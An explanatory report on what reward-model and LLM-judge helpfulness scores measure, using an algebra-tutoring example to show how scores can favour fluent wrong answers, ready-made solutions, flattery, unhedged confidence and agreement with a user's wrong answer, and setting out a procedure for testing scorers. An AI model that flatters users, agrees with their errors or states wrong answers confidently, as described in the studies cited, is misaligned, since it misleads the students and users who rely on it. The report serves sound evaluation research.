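# What a reward model's helpfulness score can and cannot show about the quality of an AI model

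## Reward models, helpfulness scores and how they are used

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher when people would probably prefer the answer. Developers build one by training a language model on many comparisons between answers, and they use it to steer a chatbot towards qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody can write down as a rule. Because the number is easy to get, researchers also average it over a few hundred answers and report the average as a measure of how helpful an AI model is. The number is then a proxy, a quantity used in place of the one that matters because it is easier to obtain. In this report, a helpfulness score is any general rating of how good an answer is for the user, whether it comes from a reward model or from an ordinary language model instructed to grade.

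Suppose a student has to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. The student writes 3x − 4 = 18, then 3x = 22, then x = 22/3, and asks an AI tutor whether that is right. Here are three replies the tutor could give:

- "So close, and your steps are really clearly laid out! The 3 has to multiply both terms in the bracket, so the left side becomes 3x − 12. Now add 12 to both sides to get 3x = 28, and divide by 3. That gives x = 28/3, or about 9.33."
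- "The 3 multiplies both terms in the bracket, so the equation is 3x − 12 = 18. Add 12 to both sides: 3x = 30. Divide by 3: x = 10."
- "Not quite. Look at your first step again. Put x = 5 into 3(x − 4), then into 3x − 4. Do you get the same number?"

The friendliest reply explains the rule correctly and then adds 12 to 18 and gets 28. The full solution is correct but leaves the student nothing to do, which makes it a case of answer-giving: supplying the solution the student was meant to work out. The hint is scaffolding, help that lets a student take the next step without doing the step for them. (The two expressions come to 3 and 11, so the student can see that they differ.)

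How a general helpfulness score ranks AI tutors' replies depends on what its raters tended to choose, and few of those raters were teaching anyone algebra. A school that picks a tutor by average score could therefore end up with one that teaches incorrect math or does students' homework for them. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) supports this concern. It describes a reward model trained specifically on contrasting tutor replies, which judged such replies better than general-purpose reward models did.

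### Where the comparisons come from

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label marking which one was better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI collected such pairs for InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, so 33,000 prompts produced a much larger number of pairs.

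The labels were noisy, with two contractors agreeing about 73% of the time. The contractors had not written the prompts, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor might misread what the user wanted. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first when labelling the reward model's training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

Anthropic's early procedure was looser. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn, and they picked the more helpful and honest one. They mostly relied on their own idea of "helpful". The researchers told them that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often chose replies with broken web links. Their choices matched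 those of Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The collection of preference data has changed a good deal since then. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained on 26 million of them. Human annotators checked a small core under a strict protocol that required them to use a search engine for factual claims and to test code by running it. Language models, guided by those human labels, then helped to label and filter the rest. This is more careful than asking a crowdworker for a gut reaction, but it means that "human preference" in a current reward model may be largely a language model's estimate of human preference.

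### From pairs to a number

To turn pairs into scores, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r₁ and r₂ for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to

P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference, usually written σ(r₁ − r₂). Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out how the fitting works. Developers take an existing language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number instead of the next word. They run it on the prompt with the chosen answer, run it again with the rejected answer, and compute

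loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

They then adjust the model's weights to bring the loss down, averaged over all the pairs. Some values make the formula concrete:

| Score difference (answer 1 minus answer 2) | Probability that answer 1 wins | Loss if the rater chose answer 1 | Loss if the rater chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

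When a reward model scores one answer far above another, its training loss is small if the rater chose the higher-scored answer and large if the rater chose the other. If raters choose one kind of answer over another 73% of the time, the loss is lowest when the preferred kind scores about 1 point higher. The fitted scores therefore summarize how often raters chose one kind of answer over another.

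The loss has no term for whether 18 + 12 is 30. If raters skim and choose the friendly reply with the wrong sum over the correct full solution in 73% of comparisons, the best possible fit scores the wrong reply one point higher. The reward model is working correctly in that case, because it is trained to predict the raters' choices and has done so.

Helpfulness scores can predict raters' choices rather well. Bai and colleagues tested whether the difference between two replies' scores predicted how often raters preferred the higher-scoring one. For a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, the predicted and actual rates were very close. But accuracy fell when both replies had high scores, which makes the scores less reliable for comparing two strong AI models.

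### Why one score means nothing alone

In an invented example, the tutoring replies score 2.0 for the friendly reply with the wrong sum, 1.5 for the full solution and 0.4 for the hint. The formula gives the friendly reply a 62% chance of beating the full solution and an 83% chance of beating the hint. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the differences at 0.5 and 1.6, so the probabilities and the loss don't change, and training doesn't favor either set of scores.

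A score of 2.0 can therefore be judged good or bad only by comparing it with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The zero point is also a convention. For example, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

The constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, because each training pair compares two answers to the same prompt. These constants cancel when we compare two AI models' average scores on the same prompts, but if the models answer different prompts, the gap between their averages may come from the prompts alone. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the Bradley-Terry model does not determine an AI model's expected score on a prompt.

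In practice the constants are not random. The same researchers drew 32 answers per prompt from each of five AI models and found that a linear predictor given only the prompt explained roughly half of the variation in average score under one reward model. They suspected that training on many prompts with few answers each pushes a reward model towards a common scale, but called this speculation.

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how far that common scale can be trusted. On HelpSteer2, a public set of answers with human ratings, between 34% and 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores came from differences between prompts, compared with about zero for the human ratings. The reward models gave answers to some prompts higher scores overall than answers to others, even though people rated them about the same on average.

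Still, the prompt-level part of the raw scores carries some real information, though there is no guarantee of how much. On the older HelpSteer set, where human ratings did vary by prompt, the researchers selected the top-scoring 30% of answers and checked their human ratings. Subtracting each prompt's typical score before selecting lowered those ratings for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

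Fixed thresholds work poorly across datasets. A threshold that kept 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2 for five of the six models. A claim that "80% of replies scored above the helpfulness threshold" is therefore not very informative unless the threshold was set on similar prompts.

Even when two models answer identical prompts, the one that scores higher on most of them can also have the lower average. Suppose one tutor's replies score 0.2 higher than its rival's on nine prompts and 3 lower on the tenth. It wins nine comparisons out of ten, but its average is 0.12 lower. The mean alone doesn't show this, so it is worth asking for the win rate as well.

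### Reward models and LLM judges

Many published helpfulness scores come from an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade or compare answers, rather than from a reward model. The judge often works from a rubric, a written list of criteria. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) contrasts this with a trained reward model, which gets no such list. The reward model receives the conversation and returns a number, and any criteria it has are implicit in its weights.

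This gives a judge some apparent advantages: its criteria can be inspected, it can explain a grade, and a grade such as "8 out of 10" seems meaningful by itself. The third advantage is weaker than it seems. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, as judges on a fixed scale. About half of the variation in their grades on HelpSteer2 was between prompts, much as with the reward models.

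Including a criterion in the rubric doesn't guarantee that the grade reflects it. Even if the rubric lists accuracy, the judge still has to notice that 18 + 12 is not 28. In the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), Bloomberg researcher Sebastian Gehrmann cites two studies in which more detailed judging instructions made little difference to how well judges performed.

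Reward models and judges are both usually language models, and both tend to give longer answers higher scores, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026). Their uses also overlap. Judges label the pairs that reward models train on, as in the Skywork data, and a judge can replace a reward model during training. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) did this with an open model that graded answers from 0 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy, clarity, relevance and safety. Readers of a reported score should find out which kind of scorer produced it, but knowing this isn't enough to tell whether the score tracks correctness or good teaching.

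### Training, choosing and reporting

Developers use these scores in three ways. In training, the AI model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the AI model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score; Bai and colleagues usually drew 16. Developers also filter training data by score, which is a variant of best-of-N.

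The remaining use, reporting the score as a measure of quality, needs the most care because any error in the score carries over into the conclusion. When a score is used only to train a model or pick an answer, someone can still measure the result by other means and find out that the score was poor.

Researchers can easily move from using reward-model scores to choose between models to reporting the scores as results. Ouyang and colleagues used them to decide which version of a model to keep, and to settle a contest between two of the researchers over who could write the better prompt. Bai and colleagues treated score differences as interchangeable with win rates and with differences in Elo rating, the system used to rank chess players, at about 174 Elo points per point of score. That conversion is fair if the raters are the right people to ask and the answers resemble those in the training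 data, but the result is still a prediction of what raters would choose.

*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) reports a "Helpfulness Score", which is the average grade, from 0 to 10, that GPT-4o-mini gave as judge. The grading criteria include whether an answer is direct, clear, complete, useful and logically structured. The friendly reply with the wrong sum could score well on most of these.

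*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) used average reward-model scores to measure the "perceived quality" of mathematics training data, then trained small models on the data. The datasets that helped the small models most got some of the lower scores from all three reward models tested. Agreement among reward models is therefore weak evidence that their scores are accurate, because they may have learned the same preferences.

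Gehrmann argues that reward models and evaluation metrics do the same job, which is to score the quality of generated text. People use reward model scores to train models and metric scores to report results. Researchers in the two fields rarely cite each other. In Gehrmann's sample of papers from 2021 to 2025, citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total.

The drawback is that each field repeats the other's mistakes. Before reward models, researchers trained translation and summarisation systems on metrics that counted the words an output shared with a reference text. The systems learned to produce clumsy text that scored well because it was full of the right words. Learned reward models fixed the clumsiness but introduced other problems, including higher scores for longer or more confident answers. They can also give high scores to text that reads well but is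 wrong.

Gehrmann supports the argument with two small experiments. The first compared a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters to much larger language models at picking the better of two translations that were close in quality. The metric was more accurate from English into Chinese (86% against 80% for GPT-4o) but less accurate from Chinese into English (59% against 77%). The second tested whether models could tell if a source article supported a summary. A model trained for this task correlated with human judgements at 0.59, compared with 0.42 to 0.50 for prompted language models, though it had the advantage of training data from the same source as the test data. The results are mixed, but they show that a large general model is not automatically the best scorer of a specific quality.

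Gehrmann does not want the two fields to merge, though, because of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A developer who trains a tutor on a score and then reports the same score has no independent evidence that the tutor improved. Metrics also tend to cover one narrow quality with a fixed definition, while a reward model has to handle every kind of request. Whether x = 28/3 solves the student's equation is one such narrow question. It does not, because 3(x − 4) would then equal 16 instead of 18.

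## Why fluent wrong answers and ready-made solutions can score well

A rater who skims the friendly reply may miss the wrong sum (18 + 12 is 30, not 28) and choose the reply for its tone. If someone then points out the error, the rater will probably change their choice. The reply scored well because the rater didn't know about the error.

The full solution contains no mistakes. A rater can check every line, see exactly where the student went wrong, and still rate the solution as more helpful than the hint, because it answers the question and the hint doesn't. Knowing more about the reply wouldn't change that rating. Here the score measures how well a reply meets the request, while the school wants to know how much the student learns from it.

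It matters whether a rater missed an error or preferred a full solution, because the two problems have different remedies. Unnoticed errors become rarer as raters catch more mistakes and AI models make fewer. Neither change makes a full solution less attractive to a rater, and a stronger AI model may well write a clearer one.

### How errors get past raters

Raters can judge an answer's tone at a glance, but checking its facts takes effort. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how this affects ratings. One group of crowdworkers rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked whether each answer contained any of ten types of error. The researchers then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and errors in restating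 the user's own material lowered it much less.

That result doesn't show whether raters missed the factual errors or saw them and didn't mind. A second experiment suggests they missed many. The researchers gave AI models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously, had crowdworkers mark errors as before, and also checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers found a factual error in | The researchers found one in | First figure as a share of the second |
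|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% of answers | 20.3% of answers | 21% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which contained the most, although they had been instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The last column is only a rough guide to how many errors they caught, since the researchers checked a subset of the answers and some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been wrong. The researchers also knew what they were hoping to find, but it would take a lot of bias to produce differences this large.

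Assertiveness also correlated with overall ratings (0.68). Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, because good answers may sound more assured.

An answer can sound confident without any expression of certainty. For *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), Zhou, Hwang and colleagues showed people hard trivia questions with the opening words of an AI model's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. People relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty. "That gives x = 28/3" is a similarly plain statement.

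Training in the subject helps raters find errors, but they can still miss many. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 power-engineering students who had to identify the errors in an answer by the AI model ChatGPT o1, which contained three. Eleven students found all three, seven found none, and on average the students found 56% of the errors. One student had worked the problem independently, reached the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and didn't know how to proceed. Unlike most raters, these students knew they were looking for errors.

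Chatbot users rarely correct wrong answers either. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had a language model label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of it. In one common pattern, which they call the confidence trap, the AI model states a wrong answer with full confidence and the user accepts it. The 79% overstates how often people are fooled, because many users left after one question, and some may have done so because they saw that the answer was bad. Among longer conversations that went wrong, the share was 50%. When they had newer AI models answer 2,000 of the same prompts, failures were much less common, but most were still invisible. A developer who trains on users' complaints or thumbs-down clicks will therefore miss many errors.

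### How many errors raters have to catch

Raters don't need to catch every error for the score to favor correct answers. Suppose they compare a correct answer with a wrong one that is more polished. They notice the error with probability d, and then they always reject the wrong answer. If they don't notice it, they choose the polished answer with probability 0.7. The wrong answer then wins with probability

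P = 0.7(1 − d)

The Bradley-Terry formula turns this into a score difference, ln(P / (1 − P)), which is what a perfectly fitted reward model would learn:

| Probability of noticing the error (d) | Wrong answer wins | Score advantage of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 0.29 | 50% | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 35% | −0.62 |
| 0.9 | 7% | −2.59 |

At d = 0.2 the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher, even though every rater who saw the error rejected it. At d = 0.5 it learns the opposite. The sign changes at d = 0.29. If we use the rough shares from the crowdworker experiment as values of d, the wrong answer wins 64% of the time when it is assertive, 55% when the AI model had no instruction about tone, and 30% when it is cautious. (In reality a confident tone would also raise the 0.7, so it helps the wrong answer twice.)

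If raters who miss the error choose the polished answer with probability p, the two answers tie when raters notice a fraction d = 1 − 1/(2p) of the errors. This fraction rises as polish becomes more attractive, from 0.17 for p = 0.6 to 0.44 for p = 0.9, but it never exceeds 0.5. So if raters notice more than half of the errors, wrong answers lose on average, however well written they are.

The average can hide large differences between kinds of error, though. Suppose half the errors are obvious, with d = 0.9, and half are subtle, with d = 0.1. The average d is 0.5, and wrong answers win only 35% of comparisons overall, but those with subtle errors win 63% of theirs. A reward model trained on these labels could do well on a test full of obvious errors and still score subtly wrong answers above correct ones. Training an AI model on the score can also make its wrong answers more convincing,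 which lowers d further.

Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't solve this, because a majority vote strengthens whichever tendency the raters already have. If five independent raters each choose the wrong answer with probability 0.56, the majority chooses it 61% of the time. If that probability is 0.35, the majority chooses it only 24% of the time.

Giving raters better information raises d. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public set of human preference labels, encouraged annotators to search the internet while judging. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) went further in a smaller audit by showing annotators the correct answer beside the two responses. It told them to judge mainly on correctness and to consider length, fluency and politeness only when the responses were otherwise tied. With this protocol, d should be close to 1 for any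 error that affects the final answer. But the protocol only works for questions with a known answer, and it would not help the hint against the full solution, since the full solution is correct.

### What the reward model adds

Even when the labels are reasonably good, a reward model can learn a style bias, where its score responds to length, formatting, confidence or tone though the content is no better. Style is easier to detect than correctness, so if it is at all correlated with the labels, the model can learn to predict them from style instead of correctness.

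In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to have more of one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Both versions had been rewritten, so a difference in score should come from the feature and not from the rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdict with the scores of four reward models.

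The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of comparisons. For jargon and vagueness, they differed in more than 50%, which is worse than chance. Across the five features, the reward models tended to favor responses with more of a feature (correlation +0.36), while people slightly favored responses with less (−0.12).

The researchers then looked at 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair used a structured format, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, which is barely a preference. Training seems able to turn a slight imbalance in the labels into a strong one in the score, although the rewritten answers were artificial and a panel of three is a noisy standard. List formatting was the exception, because people liked lists too. The reward models usually scored lists higher, but they disagreed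 with people in only about 15% of pairs.

LLM judges had similar problems, choosing the more flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

The penalty on hedged wording follows the same pattern. Zhou and colleagues took an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project and scored short replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, expressions of certainty such as "I'm sure it's" averaged 0.82, and hedges such as "I think it's" averaged −1.86. In the reward model's training data, annotators had slightly disfavored both certainty and hedging, although the researchers had expected them to favor confident language. Expressions of certainty appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, and hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones.

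By the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points between a plain statement and a hedge means that raters would choose the plain statement more than 99% of the time. Even if raters preferred the plain statement 60–40, the formula would give a gap of only 0.4 points. Part of the difference may come from the test, since the replies contained little besides the phrase being tested. But the gap shows that a style bias in the score need not match any in the labels.

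More recent reward models still have this problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of correct answers to school math problems and paired them with wrong answers stated directly. The hedged correct answer got the higher score in only 25% to 47% of pairs. On general-knowledge questions some of the newer models did better, up to 78%, so the penalty for hedging doesn't always outweigh correctness. Even so, a tutor that honestly signals doubt could score lower than one that is confidently wrong.

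Length bias, by contrast, has changed direction. Fein and colleagues paired correct and incorrect solutions of similar length, then repeated the test with the correct solution padded to nearly three times as many words. The table gives pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the correct solution scored higher. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Correct solution of normal length | Correct solution padded out |
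|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model's scores were no better than guesses until the correct solution became longer, and then they looked accurate. The newer models, whose developers tried to remove the preference for long answers, score long correct solutions too low. Adjusting a reported score for length on the assumption that longer answers score higher could therefore easily make the score less accurate.

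Reward models can also favor answers that agree with the user, which matters for tutoring. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion to the user's message. With that suggestion added, the reward models scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Students often show their own wrong answer and ask if it is right, as ours did with x = 22/3, so a tutor that agreed might score better than it should.

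### Scoring an answer without an answer key

Removing every style bias would not make a reward model good at math. The model isn't given the answer x = 10, so to score the friendly reply low for the right reason, it must in effect solve the equation or at least redo the addition. The usual kind of reward model has to do this in a single reading, without writing out any working. An LLM judge can write out its working first, but can still make mistakes in it.

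The experiment on length gives a sense of how much of the problem is style. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal activations that tracked length, and subtracted it. For the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model, accuracy on padded solutions rose from 71.0% to 81.4%. On solutions of normal length it stayed where it was, at 84.5% compared with 84.9% before. The other newer models behaved similarly. The correction removed most of the damage from padding in three of the four, but the 15% to 25% of ordinary pairs that they got wrong remained wrong. Those mistakes are more likely to be failures to work out which solution is correct. (A similar subtraction reduced the hedging penalty, but did not fix the agreement with users' wrong answers.)

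Even reward models trained on correctness labels instead of preferences can pick correct math solutions almost as often without the question as with it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested several such models by deleting the question and leaving only the solution. An AI model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked one. Averaged over four test sets, the pick was correct 66.5% of the time with the question and 66.1% without it.

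This result is limited evidence because the AI model in that test was strong. It scored 64.4% with no selection, the reward model added only 2.1 points, and deleting the question removed 0.4 of those points. With a weaker Llama-based AI model, picking from eight solutions raised accuracy from 24.8% to 35.2% with the question and to 32.2% without it. So about 70% of the reward model's benefit remained without the question.

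Replacing the question with one from a different problem did much more harm. In the same Llama test, accuracy fell to 24.0%, slightly below accuracy without selection, so the reward models evidently use the question when they have it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found similar behavior in general reward models, which scored an answer higher with its own prompt than with any of four random prompts 94% to 97% of the time. But detecting that an answer belongs to a different prompt is much easier than detecting that an answer to the right prompt is wrong.

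Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is consistent with itself. That may be too strong, since a good solution usually restates the problem, and a human marker could also grade many solutions without seeing the question. But a check for internal consistency would miss the mistake in our example's friendly reply, which never writes down the number 18. The reply says that the left side becomes 3x − 12, adds 12 to both sides, and gets 3x = 28. Those steps would be correct for 3(x − 4) = 16, so the mistake is visible only when the reply is compared with the question. Benchmarks such as RM-Bench test for this kind of failure by varying correctness and style separately.

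Errors like this matter less as they become rarer. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors reviewed each message that LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, drafted for a student. They flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or about 0.1%. In one of the five, LearnLM misquoted a student as saying that the highest common factor of 6 and 9 was 2. The tutors could only count errors they noticed, so the true figure may be higher. Still, if an AI model makes mistakes anywhere near this rarely, the errors a reward model misses will hardly change its average score, which will depend mainly on how the reward model scores its correct replies.

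### When a fully informed rater still picks the solution

Suppose every rater is a careful mathematician, and 75% of them say the full solution is more helpful than the hint. The fitted score difference is ln 3, or about 1.1 points in favor of the solution. Hiring twice as many mathematicians would make the estimate more precise but would not move it towards the hint.

These raters are judging reasonably. Hosking and colleagues' instructions for overall ratings asked crowdworkers to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves and to say how happy they would be with each response. Someone who sends an equation to a chatbot usually wants it solved. Satisfaction with the response is a sensible definition of helpfulness for most users, and a score based on it is useful for choosing a general assistant. But a school would be wrong to read the same score as a measure of teaching.

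Learners can give higher ratings to a tutor that teaches them less. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared two AI tutors for programming students. One led students through a scaffolded dialogue, and the other suggested improved prompts that they could copy and paste. Students with the dialogue tutor did worse on the tasks at first. By the final session they did about as well as the others and had learned more, yet they gave their tutor lower ratings. The researchers suspect that the ratings mainly reflected ease of use.

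*Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found a different mismatch between ratings and learning in an online experiment on feedback after mistakes. Participants rated explanations of the correct answer as more effective than simply being shown it, but the explanations did not reliably improve learning, so ratings are not a reliable guide to how much people learn. The study also tested a tutor that responded to each error with guiding questions, which took longer but which participants found more interesting and less frustrating. People therefore don't always dislike scaffolding, and a high rating doesn't always mean the tutor gave too much away.

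A better question for raters is which reply would leave the student more able to solve the next equation alone. That is closer to what the school wants to know, and teachers would probably answer it better than crowdworkers. But the answer is a prediction about a student, and raters can get it wrong in the way that participants got explanations wrong. Correcting them requires testing students, because no line in the reply would show the mistake.

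Answer-giving is common, but how much harm it does is less certain. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) classified 14,637 AI replies to 203 students in a university course by how much of the work each reply did. More than 95% fell into the categories "Explaining" and "Solving". The level of help added little to predictions of the students' exam results once Lee and Park accounted for earlier grades and for how the students conducted the conversations. This is only weak evidence that answer-giving is harmless, because nearly all the replies were at the same end of the scale, which left few scaffolded conversations to compare.

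A randomised experiment is better at detecting harm. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes one in Turkey in which high school students who used AI to study math learned less than students who practised without it. That is a reason for concern about AI help in general, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of giving answers from the effects of everything else the AI did.

### What a score for one turn leaves out

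A reward model gives the same score to the same prompt and answer, whoever the student is. Suppose two students send identical messages containing 3x − 4 = 18. One momentarily forgot that the 3 multiplies both terms and needs only the hint. The other has never understood what the bracket means, has already had two hints, and might be helped more by a worked example. The hint gets the same score for both. The earlier conversation can reveal some of the difference, but only if the student has said something that shows it.

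The reward model also scores the hint before the student replies, so the score can't take the reply into account. The hint asks the student to put x = 5 into both expressions. If the student writes back "3 and 11, so the 4 gets multiplied too", the hint worked, but if the reply is "I got 11 both times", it hasn't worked yet.

Common labelling procedures have the same limit. For HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators saw a conversation but judged only its last reply. The researchers had also replaced the earlier AI replies with replies from other models, so the user's follow-up messages responded to text the annotators never saw. Those messages are therefore poor evidence of how well an earlier reply had worked.

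The same problem arises outside teaching when a request is ambiguous and a good assistant may need to ask what the user means. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) argue in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that an annotator who sees only one turn has trouble judging the value of a clarifying question, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much. A hint has the same disadvantage because it looks incomplete until the other person responds.

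They solved this by continuing the conversation before labelling it. For each ambiguous question, they simulated several users who meant different things, had each one answer the clarifying question, and let the AI model reply again. The label depended on how many users got the answer they wanted. If a direct answer did equally well, they favoured it so that the AI model wouldn't learn to ask needless questions. Training on these labels improved results by 4 to 5 percentage points over ordinary single-turn labels, on a measure that combines the share of wanted answers the system gave with the share of its answers that were right.

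For tutoring, this label would need a different end point. Zhang and colleagues could end the conversation when the user had the right answer, but a tutor can reach that point in one turn by giving the student the answer, x = 10. The conversation would have to continue until the student tried a new equation alone, such as 5(x − 2) = 35, and the label would depend on whether the student got x = 9.

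## How to test whether a score notices wrong mathematics

To test whether a helpfulness score detects wrong mathematics, researchers score a correct and an incorrect answer to each of a few hundred questions. They then calculate the pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. Random scoring would give about 50%. The same test works for reward models and LLM judges. Choosing the answers takes more care than scoring them, because a scorer can achieve high accuracy based on length or layout alone.

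The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect questions from the intended use, such as students' messages to a tutor.
2. Get correct and incorrect answers to each question from the same AI model.
3. Check every label, by program where possible and otherwise by hand.
4. Match the style of the two answers, or write each answer in several styles and compare every combination.
5. Score the answers. If an LLM judge compares them in pairs, run each pair in both orders.
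6. Report the accuracy for each combination of styles, with a confidence interval.

### Choosing questions and answers

A scorer is less likely to have been trained on questions from real use than on questions from public tests of AI models, which many benchmarks reuse. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) took about 70% of its prompts from unreleased messages that people had typed to a chatbot. For a tutoring score, the equivalent is a set of students' messages with their mistakes left in.

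Both answers should come from the same AI model. Earlier benchmarks often paired a strong model's answer with a weak model's to save on labelling, but Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that a scorer can pass such a test by recognizing the strong model's style. For their math questions, they ran GPT-4o several times on each competition problem, checked its final answers against the known ones, and kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. They dropped problems that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong.

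This precaution may matter less than it seems. Malik and colleagues built a set of factual questions with all the answers from one model, then again with answers from several, and found no clear difference in difficulty. But they also found that reward models slightly favor text from the language model they started out as, so it is safest to test with answers from the AI model whose score is in question.

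The errors can be natural, meaning an AI model made them while trying to answer correctly, or planted, meaning it inserted them because someone told it to. Malik and colleagues tested reward models on the same factual questions with natural errors alone, planted errors alone, and a mixture. The reward models did worst on the natural errors.

One possible reason is that a planted error often contradicts the text around it. In the friendly reply to our student, the later steps follow consistently from the wrong sum to x = 28/3. If someone had planted an error by changing only the last line of a correct reply, 3x = 30 would appear directly above x = 28/3, and a scorer could detect the contradiction without looking at the question. Tests built from planted errors therefore probably overstate how well a score detects mistakes, although the comparison covered factual questions and not mathematics.

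Natural errors take a lot of work to collect from a good model. In the UK classroom trial, LearnLM made about one factual error per 720 drafts. At that rate, someone would have to check roughly 145,000 drafts to collect 200 errors. Harder questions produce errors sooner, and so does a weaker AI model, which is a reasonable choice as long as it also supplies the correct answers. If the budget only allows for planted errors, testers should say so when they report the results.

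Labels need checking even when the questions have definite answers. For the math part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues had several AI models answer each question five times, took the most common answer as correct, and had a language model mark the other answers against it. They then checked every example by hand, because differences in rounding, units and wording caused marking mistakes. A solution can also reach the right answer through wrong working, which matters when the model is used as a tutor.

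Wrong labels make a good scorer look worse. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a scorer that is 90% accurate will appear 86% accurate, and a perfect one will appear 95% accurate.

### Separating style from correctness

Two answers from the same AI model can still differ in length and layout. In RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues therefore produced every answer in three styles. The first was GPT-4o's usual detailed answer, with Markdown headings, bullet points and bold text. They had GPT-4o remove the formatting to make a plain-text version, then summarize that to make a concise one. In mathematics, the three versions averaged about 720, 500 and 320 tokens (words or parts of words), and correct and incorrect answers were almost the same length. Anyone copying this method should check the labels again after the rewriting, because a summary can leave out the line with the error.

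Each question then has three correct and three incorrect answers, which gives nine comparisons:

| | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: concise** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed with Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

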